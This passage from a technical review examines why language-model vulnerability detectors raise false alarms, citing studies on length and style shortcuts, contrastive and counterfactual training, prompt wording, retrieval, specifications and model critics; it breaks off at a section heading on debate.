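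In the training data, longer functions are more often vulnerable. In PrimeVul, the rate is 0.27% among the shortest fifth of functions and 9.38% among the longest fifth, so a model can do well by treating long functions as suspicious. But repairs usually add checks, and 81% of the repairs in the training data made the function longer. When a repair lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable and repaired versions correctly in only 25.8% of pairs.

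One example is a function in the operating system SerenityOS that reads ZIP files. The vulnerable version didn't check the lengths of certain fields, so it could read past the end of its data. The repair added the checks. CodeBERT flagged the repaired version but not the vulnerable one. It did flag the vulnerable version when the researchers inserted wordless comments as long as the repair.

To test this on more code, Bian and colleagues chose 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and inserted unrelated comments into the vulnerable version only. The table shows how often each detector then gave the vulnerable version the higher probability.

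| Detector | No padding | Padded to equal length | Padded by twice the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 83% | 91% |
| CodeT5 | 19% | 77% | 89% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 56% | 70% |
| UniXcoder | 28% | 49% | 59% |

Comments do not affect how a program runs, so a detector that judged what the code does would have ignored them. Length is an important cue, but the detectors also react to what the extra text contains. When the padding consisted only of hyphens, CodeBERT ranked just 28% of the equal-length pairs correctly.

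### Project style and risky surroundings

In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identify three causes of false alarms: length, project style, and risky code that a repair leaves in place. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to give each function a vulnerability score without writing any explanation. The score is meant to tell a security team which functions to review first.

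Training data can lead a model to treat a project's style as a sign of a vulnerability. After removing everything related to their test set, Zhao and colleagues had only 197 vulnerable functions and 5,026 safe ones for training. They added 3,357 vulnerable functions from public records of past vulnerabilities, but these records supplied no safe ones. The model could therefore label the added functions correctly by recognising the formatting and naming habits of their projects. The researchers then tested it on 1,924 unchanged functions from the same files as the recorded flaws. They had kept these functions out of training and treated them as safe, but the model flagged 94.0% of them.

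The evidence on length is weaker in this study. Ranking functions by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the main test set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 means guessing. Jev, a commercial scoring model, reached 0.743 overall but 0.706 among functions of similar length. Zhao and colleagues take this drop as a sign that Jev gives long functions higher scores. Their own system has a better AUROC in both comparisons, but it drops slightly more, from 0.814 to 0.768, so it also still depends on length.

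Repaired code keeps a high score because the code around the repair still looks risky. A repair may add one bounds check to a function full of pointer arithmetic and buffer copies. If a model's score reflects how dangerous those operations look in general, the function will score above the alarm threshold both before and after the repair. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that some models treat a newly added check as a sign of danger in itself. This would be understandable, since programmers tend to put checks where something could go wrong.

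### Training on C and testing on Java

Shortcuts should also cause errors when a model reviews code in a new programming language. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on C and C++ programs from Juliet and tested them on 2,740 Java programs, of which 1,325 were safe.

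More training led to more false positives. Qwen3-8B flagged 76% of the safe Java programs before training, 87% after training on about 3,100 C and C++ samples, and all of them after about 70,700 samples. Its F1 score barely changed, because F1 on a balanced test set hardly penalises flagging everything.

The researchers then gave the model with the smaller training set the same Java programs as syntax trees, which list the parts of a program by their grammatical role, such as a function call, its name and its arguments. The false positive rate fell from 86.6% to 58.3%, though the model also missed many more flaws. The rate was 55.4% on Python programs in the same form. Llama 3.1 8B improved much less, from 98.3% to 90.5%.

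Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised surface patterns in C and C++ source code, and that a syntax tree breaks up these patterns. The results for individual weaknesses partly support this. The rate fell by 53 points for weak random numbers, where safe and unsafe code often differ in a single name, such as `SecureRandom` instead of `Random`, but by only 10 points for command injection.

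But training seems to have made the model more likely to report flaws in general, even where it had no pattern to memorise. The C and C++ training data contained no examples of insecure cookies, yet Qwen3-8B went from flagging none of the safe programs in that category before training to flagging 81% afterwards.

Syntax trees alone aren't a remedy. Without training, Qwen3-8B flagged 99.9% of the safe programs when given them as trees, and after training on trees it still flagged at least 97%. The improvement appeared only when a model trained on ordinary source code received a different form of input. Chen and colleagues suggest checking each program in both forms and keeping only the reports on which they agree. At the rates they measured, this method could still flag more than half of the safe programs.

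### What is known about larger models?

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer that were trained on one narrow task. The frontier models people use to review code are far larger and haven't been trained to answer only "vulnerable" or "safe". Huang and colleagues argue that more parameters are unlikely to solve the problem, but they didn't test any larger models.

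Two results suggest that shortcuts affected large models until recently. In the test on altered code, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made twice as many false reports. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 flagged safe PrimeVul functions almost as often as vulnerable ones, much like Huang and colleagues' small models. Missing context may explain part of the GPT-4.1 result.

Newer models may know more about what individual operations do. IRIS misclassified far fewer operations with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, though RepoAudit misclassified more after its own upgrade. An agent can also open the definition of an unfamiliar function instead of guessing from its name. Even so, misclassified operations were the largest cause of Claude Code's false reports in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

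The shortcut hypothesis is well supported for small detectors and plausible for the large models of 2025. These experiments can't settle how far it applies to today's agents, because none of them altered the code that a current agent reviews and checked whether its reports changed. A team could easily test this by renaming the variables in a reported function, adding a few neutral comments and asking the agent again.

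### Training on matched groups

If models learn shortcuts because the shortcuts work on the training data, one remedy is to choose examples on which the shortcuts fail. Zhao and colleagues did this by building groups of functions from repair commits. Each group contains a vulnerable function and usually its repaired version, plus up to two functions from the same file that the commit left unchanged. The functions in a group share the project's style, so a model can't use style to tell which one is vulnerable.

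Training then works as follows:

1. The model gives every function in the group a score *s*, with *s*₀ for the vulnerable one.
2. The training program calculates a penalty, or loss, for the group:

   loss = log(e^*s*₀ + e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₘ) − *s*₀

3. It adjusts the model to reduce this loss, which raises the score of the vulnerable function relative to the others.
4. Alongside this, the model learns ordinary classification from the smaller collection that has both vulnerable and safe functions. This keeps its scores comparable between projects.

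Suppose the vulnerable function scores 2.0, its repaired version 2.5, and two other functions from the file 0.5 each. The loss is about 1.13. If the model raises all four scores by 3 because it has learned that this project is often vulnerable, the loss is still 1.13. The loss can fall only if the differences between the scores change. This method is called contrastive training because the model learns from the contrast between similar examples.

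The next table gives the share of patched pairs in which the vulnerable version scored higher. The sets of 72 and 309 pairs come from a separate dataset, TitanVul, and from projects that the model had not seen.

| Training | 271 pairs | 72 pairs | 309 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 32.8% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Groups with repaired and same-file functions | 47.6% | 62.5% | 52.4% |
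| Groups with repaired versions only | 55.7% | 80.6% | 63.1% |

Contrastive training clearly helped, but the full method still did slightly worse than chance on the main set of 271 pairs. The model learned more about repairs from groups with only the repaired version. Zhao and colleagues include the same-file functions to counter the effect of project style. The full method reduced the share of outside safe functions that the model flagged from 94.0% to 41.5%. Much of this improvement reversed the damage caused by adding outside records that contained no safe functions.

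The number of false reports at the same recall is a more practical measure. When the team set the alarm thresholds to aim for a fixed recall, ordinary classification found 264 of the 322 vulnerable functions in the main test and made 2,770 false reports. The contrastive method found 263 and made 2,466 false reports, 11% fewer. More than nine in ten of its reports were still false, so the scores are useful for deciding what to review first, but not as a list of flaws.

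### Counterfactual constraints

Bian and colleagues address function length more directly with a method called CFVul. It treats a repaired function as a counterfactual, the same code without the flaw, and constrains how the detector may respond to the difference between the flawed and repaired versions.

It makes three changes to a detector such as CodeBERT. The first is to read the whole function in overlapping pieces. CodeBERT normally reads only the first 510 tokens. In very long functions, most repairs come after that point, so the model usually receives the same input for the vulnerable and repaired versions.

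CFVul changes training by giving the detector the function's length as a separate input. For each vulnerable function and its repaired version, it sets this input to the same value and penalises the detector if the repaired version gets the higher score, so the detector has to find the difference in the code.

After training, CFVul does not use a new function's actual length. It calculates the probability once for each of a fixed set of reference lengths and averages the results. Because the set is the same for every function, the length input no longer gives long functions a higher probability.

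On PrimeVul, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 41.9% to 59.4%. For repairs that lengthened the function by more than 15%, it rose from 25.8% to 48.4%. The method also improved ranking with four other detectors and on three other datasets. Inserting comments still raised the probability in most of the padded pairs, so some dependence on length remains.

Better ranking did not make the reports more reliable. With CFVul, CodeBERT's precision went from 18.1% to 18.0%, while its recall fell from 29.6% to 20.9%. These figures imply that false reports fell from about 930 to 660 and true reports from about 206 to 145, roughly the same proportion. CFVul corrects a clear error in how the detector compares two versions of a function, but developers see reports on single functions, and for those CFVul mainly reduced the number of both true and false reports.

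Training data can also affect how well a model ranks the pairs, without any new method. CodeBERT ranked 60.2% of them correctly after training on BigVul, a dataset in which nearly every vulnerable training function also had its repaired version among the safe examples. When Bian and colleagues removed the repaired versions and retrained the model, the share fell to 47.8%.

### Making each reasoning step name its premises

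These two methods train a model to give better scores but don't take its reasoning into account. DAGVUL, by Lu and colleagues, trains the reasoning itself. The model must write its argument as numbered steps, and each conclusion must name the earlier steps it depends on. The steps form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), so every link points from a premise to a conclusion and no argument is circular.

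For the `save_name` example, such an argument could look like this:

1. Code fact: `name` has room for 32 bytes.
2. Code fact: `strcpy` copies the whole string, including its final zero byte.
3. Code fact: `handle_request` returns early if the input has more than 31 characters.
4. Inference from step 3: the string has at most 31 characters when the program reaches the copy.
5. Inference from steps 1, 2 and 4: the copy writes at most 32 bytes, which fit.
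6. Verdict from step 5: the guard works and the code is safe.

A model may write a step only after all the premises it depends on. The argument must end in a verdict, either that the flaw is real or that a guard makes the code safe, and every step must connect to a verdict. If a model claimed in step 4 that an attacker could supply 40 characters, it would have to name the supporting fact.

To create training data, Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write explanations of known vulnerabilities and their repairs, then turn the explanations into graphs. They discarded explanations that merely copied the reference answer. A small program removed steps that did not lead to a conclusion and rejected graphs in which a claim of vulnerability relied on an unsupported inference. This left 8,157 examples, about half of them repaired code.

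A model with 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate these examples. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 answers to each problem and received a reward for the better ones. Part of the reward depended on whether every step led to a verdict, which a program can check. The rest depended on whether DeepSeek-R1 rated the final explanation as matching the reference diagnosis.

The test set had 57 vulnerable functions and 57 repaired ones. The counts for Qwen3-8B were calculated from its published precision and recall with the basic prompt. A flaw counts as found only if the model gave the right cause.

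| Form of reasoning | Training | Flaws found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | none | 31 | 27 |
| Ordinary steps | imitation | 49 | 46 |
| Ordinary steps | reinforcement learning | 36 | 31 |
| Linked steps | none | 32 | 17 |
| Linked steps | imitation | 32 | 12 |
| Linked steps | imitation and reinforcement learning (DAGVUL) | 33 | 3 |

DAGVUL reduced the false reports from 27 to 3 and found two more flaws than the untrained model did when asked directly. A model trained to imitate ordinary reasoning made more correct findings, but it also flagged most of the repaired functions. Asking the untrained model for linked steps removed 10 of the 27 false reports and lost no real flaws. A model trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary steps made slightly more false reports than the untrained model did when asked directly, so the linked format probably accounts for part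 of DAGVUL's gain.

This is the best result among the training methods, but it comes from only 114 functions, so a few different verdicts would noticeably change the numbers in the table. The scoring also left out answers without a usable conclusion. This affected only one DAGVUL answer in the table, but when the prompt named the CWE, the same model's published percentages are consistent with only 76 of the 114 functions being scored.

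The gain did carry over to another model. With the CWE in the prompt, DAGVUL increased the number of flaws Llama 3.1 Nemotron 8B found from 33 to 43 and reduced its false reports from 33 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found 43 flaws but made 13 false reports in its best run with that prompt, when it was also given similar past bugs.

Linked steps can expose an unsupported conclusion, but they can't ensure that a model detects a guard. A model that left out step 3 in the `save_name` example could still use the size of the field and the behaviour of `strcpy` to build a complete argument that the copy overflows. A reader could at least see that no step mentions the caller.

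## How does the wording of the request change the number of false reports?

Few people who review code with a language model can retrain it, but all of them can change the request. The wording strongly affects how many flaws the model reports. Much of this effect is of little use, because wording that reduces false reports usually reduces true ones too.

### The same code, described differently

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They changed only a sentence or two around the code. The C and C++ code came from the 435 patched pairs in PrimeVul's test set. The Java and Python functions were all vulnerable, so the false positive rates below are for C and C++ only.

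The team asked the model in some prompts to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and in others to identify violations of them. In another pair of prompts, one mentioned the benefit of recognising safe code and the other mentioned the damage caused by a missed flaw. The team also described the code's author as an expert or a beginner, or stated that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

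On average, the task wording changed recall by 33.2%, a prior verdict by 23.5% and the description of the author by 18.4%. Each figure is the gap in recall between the reassuring and the alarming version, divided by the recall with a neutral prompt. For example, if a model finds 60% of the flaws with the neutral prompt, a gap of 20 percentage points counts as 33%.

The table shows some of the larger shifts, from the reassuring to the alarming wording.

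| Model | What changed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Next | verify guidelines → identify violations | 45% → 76% | 44% → 75% | 50% → 51% |
| Llama 3.3 | long-time → first-time contributor | 39% → 85% | 35% → 80% | 53% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | marked "SAFE" → marked "VULNERABLE" | 61% → 89% | 51% → 84% | 54% → 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | marked "SAFE" → marked "VULNERABLE" | 90% → 81% | 89% → 78% | 51% → 51% |

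Half of the functions were vulnerable, so a model that reported functions at random would have a precision of 50%. The models' precision was barely higher than that under any wording. Across all combinations of model and wording, the false positive rate rose by an average of 0.99 points for each one-point rise in recall.

It is hard to predict whether a change in wording will make a model report more or fewer flaws. GPT-5.2 reported fewer when the prompt described the code as vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 73% of the flaws with the neutral prompt, 83% when the prompt described the code's author as a principal security engineer, and 82% when it described the author as a new junior developer.

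When a model changed its verdict, it often gave an invented reason. GPT-5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe until the prompt attributed them to the security engineer. It then reported all nine as vulnerable, but identified the actual flaw in only two and was clearly wrong about five. In one of those five, duplicate names in an input file could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 reported a nonexistent dangling pointer.

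The answer format may have made these results worse. Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, told the models not to explain their thinking, and asked for the verdict before the explanation. A model without a hidden reasoning stage therefore had to answer "yes" or "no" before writing anything about the code. They also gave the models single functions, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for an agent that investigates a whole project.

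The paper treats all these shifts as cognitive biases, but that label seems too harsh for the shifts caused by prior verdicts. A scanner's finding is normally some evidence of a flaw, and the models had no information showing that the researchers had attached the same verdict to every function. But the task wording contains no information about the code, and it had the largest effect.

### A moved threshold

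One way to understand these results is to imagine that a model gives each function a suspicion score and reports it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose ten vulnerable and ten safe functions get these scores:

- Vulnerable: 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9
- Safe: 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8

| Threshold | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 54% |
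| 3 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Alarming wording lowers the threshold and reassuring wording raises it, but the scores stay the same, so the model is no better at telling flawed functions from safe ones. A useful change to a prompt has to make the scores more accurate. Suppose the model keeps the threshold at 5 but reads the callers of three safe functions, finds a length check in each and lowers their scores to 2. It still makes seven true reports but only three false ones, so its precision rises to 70%.

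To tell the two effects apart, a team has to count both true and false reports. A prompt that halves the false reports may also make the model miss real flaws, so the team needs to test it on known flaws. This applies particularly to prompts that warn about false positives. Shahriar and colleagues wrote in one prompt that recognising safe code prevents "unnecessary delays from false alarms". Compared with the neutral prompt, this reduced the false positive rate by about 25 points on average, but it also reduced recall by 25 points.

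The change in wording affected Llama 3.3 most. Its false positive rate fell from 49% to 7%, its recall fell from 52% to 11%, and its precision rose from 51% to 61%. But in a project where 1% of functions are vulnerable, more than 98% of its reports would still be false, and it would miss about nine in ten flaws.

### Naming the weakness

A request can also change what the model looks for. Almost any suspicious line can support a "yes" when the question is whether some code is vulnerable. If the question is whether the code contains an out-of-bounds write, a "yes" has to be justified by that specific flaw, and other complaints are out of scope.

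Lu and colleagues compared a general prompt with one that named the CWE. On real vulnerabilities and their repairs, the ten models' verdicts hardly improved, rising from 51.4% to 53.6% correct. Their explanations improved more. Out of 2,280 answers for each prompt, the number with both a correct verdict and the right cause rose from 766 to 903.

The improvement depended on the kind of flaw. For null pointers, the share of answers with a wrong cause fell from 72.5% to 52%. For integer overflows it stayed at 55.8%, and for out-of-bounds writes it fell by only one percentage point. Perhaps a question about null pointers directs the model to a particular pointer and a missing check, whereas to find an overflow it must still work out a range of values.

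On the Juliet programs, naming the CWE helped the stronger models much more. These counts are for the original programs, about 50 vulnerable and 50 safe.

| Model | Flaws explained correctly, general prompt → CWE named | False reports, general prompt → CWE named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 → 48 | 22 → 2 |
| Grok 4 | 37 → 45 | 20 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 → 41 | 33 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 → 2 | 38 → 29 |

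Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek made more correct reports and fewer false ones, which a change in their threshold for reporting flaws can't explain. Qwen2.5, the weakest model in this table, lost most of its correct reports.

However, the researchers always named the CWE that matched the known flaw. A reviewer looking for unknown flaws has to ask about several kinds, and each question is another chance for a false report. If a model wrongly answers yes to 4% of such questions, as Gemini did, and its errors are independent, ten questions will produce at least one false report on about a third of safe programs. It therefore makes sense to ask only about weaknesses the code could plausibly have.

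Adding a definition to the CWE's name is cheap and may prevent misunderstandings, but this experiment didn't measure its effect separately.

### What the attacker controls, and what to leave out

A model may describe a bug correctly and still produce a false positive because no realistic attacker can exploit the bug. Curl's maintainers judged that most of the reports from Anthropic's scanner were of this kind. To avoid such reports, the model needs information about who the attacker is and which inputs the program can trust.

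Anthropic included many rules of this kind in the prompt for `/security-review`, a Claude Code command that checks a programmer's latest changes. According to nikiforovall.blog (2026), about 47% of the prompt's 10,708 characters are for filtering out false positives. Some of the rules are about trust, such as the instruction to assume that attackers can't control environment variables or guess UUIDs (long identifiers).

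Other rules exclude whole kinds of report, such as denial of service, outdated libraries, memory leaks, missing hardening measures and anything in test files. The model should report only flaws it is more than 80% confident an attacker could exploit. Further model sessions then recheck each finding.

An exclusion removes true reports as well as false ones, so it has to suit the project. Under these rules, Claude Code could not have reported any memory leaks in the Linux kernel, whether or not they were real. The crash in TensorFlow Lite when a caller passes zero would probably count as denial of service and go unreported too.

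The trust rules also have exceptions. Some Unix programs run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them, and an attacker who starts one can set its environment variables. Programmers can also bypass the Rust compiler's memory protection in blocks marked `unsafe`, although Anthropic's prompt describes memory errors in Rust as impossible.

Teams should therefore write their own list. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes a version for GitHub with customizable rules for filtering out false positives and known issues. In its guide to AWS Security Agent, a similar product, AWS explains how to add a `filtering.md` file that gives the agent context about the code and excludes files or folders.

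The effect of these lists is hard to measure. Semgrep's newer prompt also included things to skip, but the company changed the models and the test code at the same time. A general instruction to minimise false positives will probably reduce both true and false reports, as the sentence about false alarms did. Specific rules should remove fewer true reports, since a rule about environment variables, for example, affects only reports that depend on them.

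### Letting the model find nothing

A request to "find the vulnerabilities" suggests that there are some. The simplest fix is to tell the model that it may report none. In *Pros and Cons! Evaluating ChatGPT on Software Vulnerability*, Yin (2024) told GPT-3.5 to answer "no" if uncertain and gave it 724 vulnerable and 12,701 safe functions from BigVul.

The model reported about 92 of the vulnerable functions and 920 of the safe ones. Its false positive rate was about 7%, but 91% of its reports were false according to BigVul's labels, which are unreliable. Yin didn't run the same prompt without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. Heelan gave the much stronger o3 a similar instruction, and most of its reports were still false. Neither result suggests that allowing a model to report nothing makes the reports it does give reliable.

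Yin also contradicted GPT-3.5 after each correct answer. The model then reversed nearly all its correct "vulnerable" verdicts, but for most kinds of weakness it reversed only 4% to 40% of its correct "safe" ones. Newer models may be more stable. Still, telling a model that it is wrong can change its answer without adding any evidence, so a withdrawn report may well have been true.

### Asking for evidence

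A reviewer can ask the model to quote the line where untrusted data enters, each call it passes through and the line where it does harm. A simple program can then check whether the quoted lines exist, which exposes invented code. A missing guard has no line to quote, so the model can instead list the callers it read and the checks it found in them. In the `save_name` example, a list without `handle_request` would show that the search was incomplete.

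The reverse error, dismissing a real flaw because of an imagined defence, is as bad as inventing a flaw, according to nikiforovall.blog. A model that calls code safe because of a guard should therefore quote the guard.

DAGVUL's linked reasoning format is the closest version of this remedy that has been measured. In the test by Lu and colleagues, it removed 10 of an untrained model's 27 false reports. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small test.

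The evidence for simply asking the model to think step by step is much weaker. Wang and Huang list an earlier result in which GPT-4o reasoned this way about PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. It had a recall of 19% and a precision of 53%, which implies a false positive rate of about 17%. It flagged few functions overall, and flagged vulnerable ones hardly more often than repaired ones. It judged both versions correctly in only 40 of 435 pairs. The small models that Huang and colleagues trained to write out their reasoning behaved similarly.

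### Retrieving similar past bugs

Another approach is to show the model past flaws that resemble the code under review, along with their repairs. *Vul-RAG* (2024) does this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search adds relevant documents to the prompt:

1. Before any review, a model compares known vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. For each pair, it writes down what the function does, what caused the flaw and how the repair removed it.
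2. When a new function arrives, a model summarises what it does, and a search retrieves up to three entries about similar functions.
3. The model takes one entry at a time and checks whether the code has the same cause and whether it already applies the same repair. If the cause is present and the repair is missing, it reports a flaw. If no entry leads to a report, it calls the function safe.

When a request describes a past bug, including the record of its repair could prevent false positives. Describing the bug alone encourages the model to look for similar code, and repaired code is very similar to the vulnerable version.

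*Vul-RAG* reports that its method more than doubled pairwise accuracy compared with four other methods. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version, in which the model judges both versions correctly. Guessing at random on each function would score 25%, and a model that always gives both versions the same answer would score 0%. The best result, with GPT-4o, was 32%.

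In *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026) repeated the experiment with open models on the original 586 test pairs from the Linux kernel. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 26% of the pairs right, as in the original study. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell from 30% to 22%, though it ran out of memory on 21 pairs. Newer and larger models did not do much better, and no model in the replication exceeded 29%.

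Two models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, reached that 29%. QwQ gained three percentage points over Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with a median answer 2.6 times as long. This is further evidence that longer reasoning alone won't solve the problem.

Some false positives arise because the retrieved repair isn't the only possible one. Suppose the search for `save_name` finds an old overflow that a programmer fixed by replacing `strcpy` with a copy function that limits the length. The new code still uses `strcpy`, so the repair looks absent. But `handle_request` prevents the overflow by rejecting long names. The model would report a flaw because it checked for the wrong guard.

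Kaniewski and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 wrote the entries in the collection of past bugs, so better entries might improve the best results the method can achieve. In a user study by the original team, the entries raised the accuracy of manual reviews from 60% to 77%, but there is little evidence that the method works as an automatic filter.

### Checking code against a specification

A past bug describes what went wrong in other code. A specification states what this code must do, so the model has a definite rule to check. Phoenix, the detector whose false positives Wang and Huang examined, uses three model stages:

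1. A slicer cuts the function down to the lines relevant to the flaw, on average from 5,298 characters to 911.
2. A second model writes the required behaviour as a specification.
3. A judge decides whether the code meets the specification.

The specifications use a format called Gherkin, with which software teams describe expected behaviour. One for the `save_name` program might read:

```gherkin
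Feature: Store user names safely
  Scenario: Reject a name that does not fit
    Given the name field has room for 32 bytes
    And the input has more than 31 characters
    When the program handles the request
    Then it returns without copying the name
```

The rule doesn't require a particular copy function or location for the check, so a judge that is given both functions can accept the check in `handle_request`.

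With the specification, the judge became much better at telling the vulnerable and repaired versions apart in patched pairs. Without it, the judge reported 44% of the vulnerable functions and about 30% of the repaired ones. In the best configuration with it, the judge reported 86% and 23%. The number of pairs in which it judged both versions correctly rose from 85 to 275, out of 427.

But the specification contains much of the answer. The model that wrote it was given the vulnerable and the repaired code, the public description of the flaw and the programmer's message about the repair. It was told to write a rule that the repaired version passes and the vulnerable one fails. The slicer had the same information, which someone searching for an unknown flaw would not have.

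Wang and Huang reply that the judge sees each version separately, and that in practice specifications could come from existing tests, security policies or human experts. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Their experiment shows that a small model can check code fairly well against a precise rule that someone already knows, but not that the method can find new flaws with the same accuracy.

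Even a good rule doesn't ensure a correct verdict. For 44 of the 60 flaws that Phoenix missed, the judge confidently concluded that the vulnerable code met the specification. In one case from PHP, a loop checks that an unsigned number is at least zero, which is always true, but the judge accepted the check.

### Two requests for the same function

The prompt that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT*, used as their starting point asks whether a program is "buggy" and requires "Yes" or "No". That question doesn't even mention security. A request can be worse still if it also suggests the answer, like this invented one about `save_name`:

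```text
A scanner marked save_name() as VULNERABLE.
Find the security vulnerabilities in it.
```

An improved request for an agent that can search the project might be:

```text
Can save_name() write past the end of a buffer (CWE-787)?
Do not report other kinds of flaw.

Attackers control everything in a network request, including the
name. They do not control the source code or the settings file.

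Before you answer, find and read every caller of save_name().

A request can require the model to quote evidence for its verdict. If the model reports a flaw, it must quote the line where the attacker's data enters, each call the data passes through and the line that overflows. If it calls the code safe, it must quote the check or rule that makes it safe. It must also list the callers it read.

Answer "flaw", "no flaw found" or "cannot tell". If you cannot
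tell, name the code or rule that you would need to see.
```

A model that follows these instructions has to open `handle_request`, where it will find the length check. It may still misread the check, but a person can find the mistake from the quoted lines.

Naming the CWE in the request is the best-supported change, though mainly for strong models and when the reviewer already suspects the right kind of flaw. Asking the model to quote evidence has indirect support from the linked reasoning format. Leaving out the scanner's verdict and the suggestion that flaws exist removes a known influence on the model's threshold for reporting a flaw, but this alone shouldn't make the model more accurate.

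The instruction to read the callers addresses a documented cause of false reports, though tests of added context have had mixed results. The statement about attackers follows from the definition of a vulnerability, but no one has measured its effect or that of the "cannot tell" answer.

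## Can other models weed out false reports?

Besides improving the request that produces the reports, a team can pass each report to a critic, a model that judges whether the report is true. Suppose a model has reported the overflow in `save_name`. A critic that is given only the function and the claim will probably accept the report, but one that is also given `handle_request` should reject it.

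Researchers have tried critics that are increasingly independent of the first model. The same model can reread its answer in the same conversation, or judge the claim in a new session without its earlier reasoning. Several copies of a model can argue for and against a report before another copy decides. The critic can also be a model from a different developer, which researchers hope will make different mistakes.

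### When a model checks its own reports

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared several of these arrangements on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talk scripts, each with five planted errors. Few of the errors were security flaws, and the reviewers searched for errors instead of judging reports, so the results apply here only indirectly.

Reviewing in the conversation that produced the text gave a precision of 26% and a recall of 28%, while reviewing in a new session gave a precision of 32% and a recall of 27%. Song had earlier presented the new session as a real improvement, but later withdrew one run of doubtful origin. Without that run, the difference in F1 is 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant. A second review in the same conversation lowered precision to 21% and recall to 23%.

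Galea Curmi and Wilde tested new sessions on real security reports. Each model re-examined its own findings under a prompt that told it to restate the claim, trace the data and construct a concrete attack. To reject a finding, it had to name the specific protection that made the code safe. For 12 of the models, the researchers then also checked the rejected reports, using working exploits and a model from another family.

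The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, of which 680 were true, 541 were false and 11 stayed undecided. More than half of the rejections were wrong, but fewer real findings were lost than this suggests, because the models often rejected one report of a flaw and kept another report of the same flaw. Counting each finding once, the models kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, about 10%. These counts include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The published error rates imply that about 700 false findings also passed the check, so it raised precision by at most seven percentage points, to about 85%.

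The share of real findings lost depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its real findings and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%. Grok 4.6 rejected only nine reports, and all nine were true.

A model that grades the results can make a filter look better than it is. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a system that searches web applications for missing access checks and then tries to falsify its own findings. The falsification step cut the number of findings by a third, and a verifier model rated the shorter list more precise. A security reviewer then judged 100 of the findings without seeing the verifier's decisions. On the 73 that both treated as claims about authorization, the verifier's confirmation rates with and without the step differed by seven points, while the reviewer's differed by only one. The step saved reading time, but the human audit doesn't confirm that it made the list more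 precise.

### A mock trial

Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, present VulTrial, which gives four copies of a model the roles of a courtroom:

1. A "security researcher" lists possible flaws in a function, with reasons and consequences.
2. A "code author" answers each claim, either refuting it or accepting it and proposing a fix.
3. A "moderator" summarises both sides.
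4. A "review board" reads everything and rules on each claim.

VulTrial reports the function only if the board finds at least one flaw valid, highly severe and in need of an immediate fix.

The next table shows results with GPT-4o on the 435 patched pairs from PrimeVul. The first three measures are calculated from the published pair results. The last four rows use a moderator that the team trained on 50 example pairs.

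| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, step by step | 19% | 17% | 54% | 9% |
| GPTLens | 66% | 62% | 51% | 10% |
| VulTrial | 60% | 53% | 53% | 19% |
| VulTrial, trained moderator | 57% | 47% | 55% | 22% |
| … without the code author | 78% | 74% | 52% | 14% |
| … without the moderator | 16% | 15% | 51% | 7% |
| … with three rounds of argument | 63% | 56% | 53% | 19% |

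Widyasari and colleagues emphasise that VulTrial doubled the share of pairs judged correctly, but it also tripled the false positive rate and left precision unchanged. Much of the change comes from a lower threshold for reporting, which is unsurprising because the procedure begins with a request for all potential vulnerabilities.

Removing the code author is a better test of what a defender contributes. The defender lowered the false positive rate from 74% to 47%, but it also lowered recall from 78% to 57%. It thus eliminated about 36% of the false reports and 26% of the true ones, which shows a real but weak ability to tell them apart.

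GPTLens (2023) is now mainly of historical interest. It uses an auditor to propose flaws and a critic to score each one for correctness, severity and profitability to an attacker. Correctness counts for only half of the final score, and GPTLens reports any flaw that scores at least 5 out of 9. A claim rated 1 for correctness can therefore still be reported if the critic rates the flaw as severe and profitable enough. *VulAgent* (2025) measured false positive rates above 90% for both GPTLens and VulTrial on another dataset, SVEN. Even so, *TitanCA* (2026) uses VulTrial to make the final decision in a pipeline that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities.

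A trial also can't supply evidence that none of the roles has. If all four see only `save_name`, the code author can suggest that a caller checks the length, but the board can't tell whether that's true.

### The case for debate

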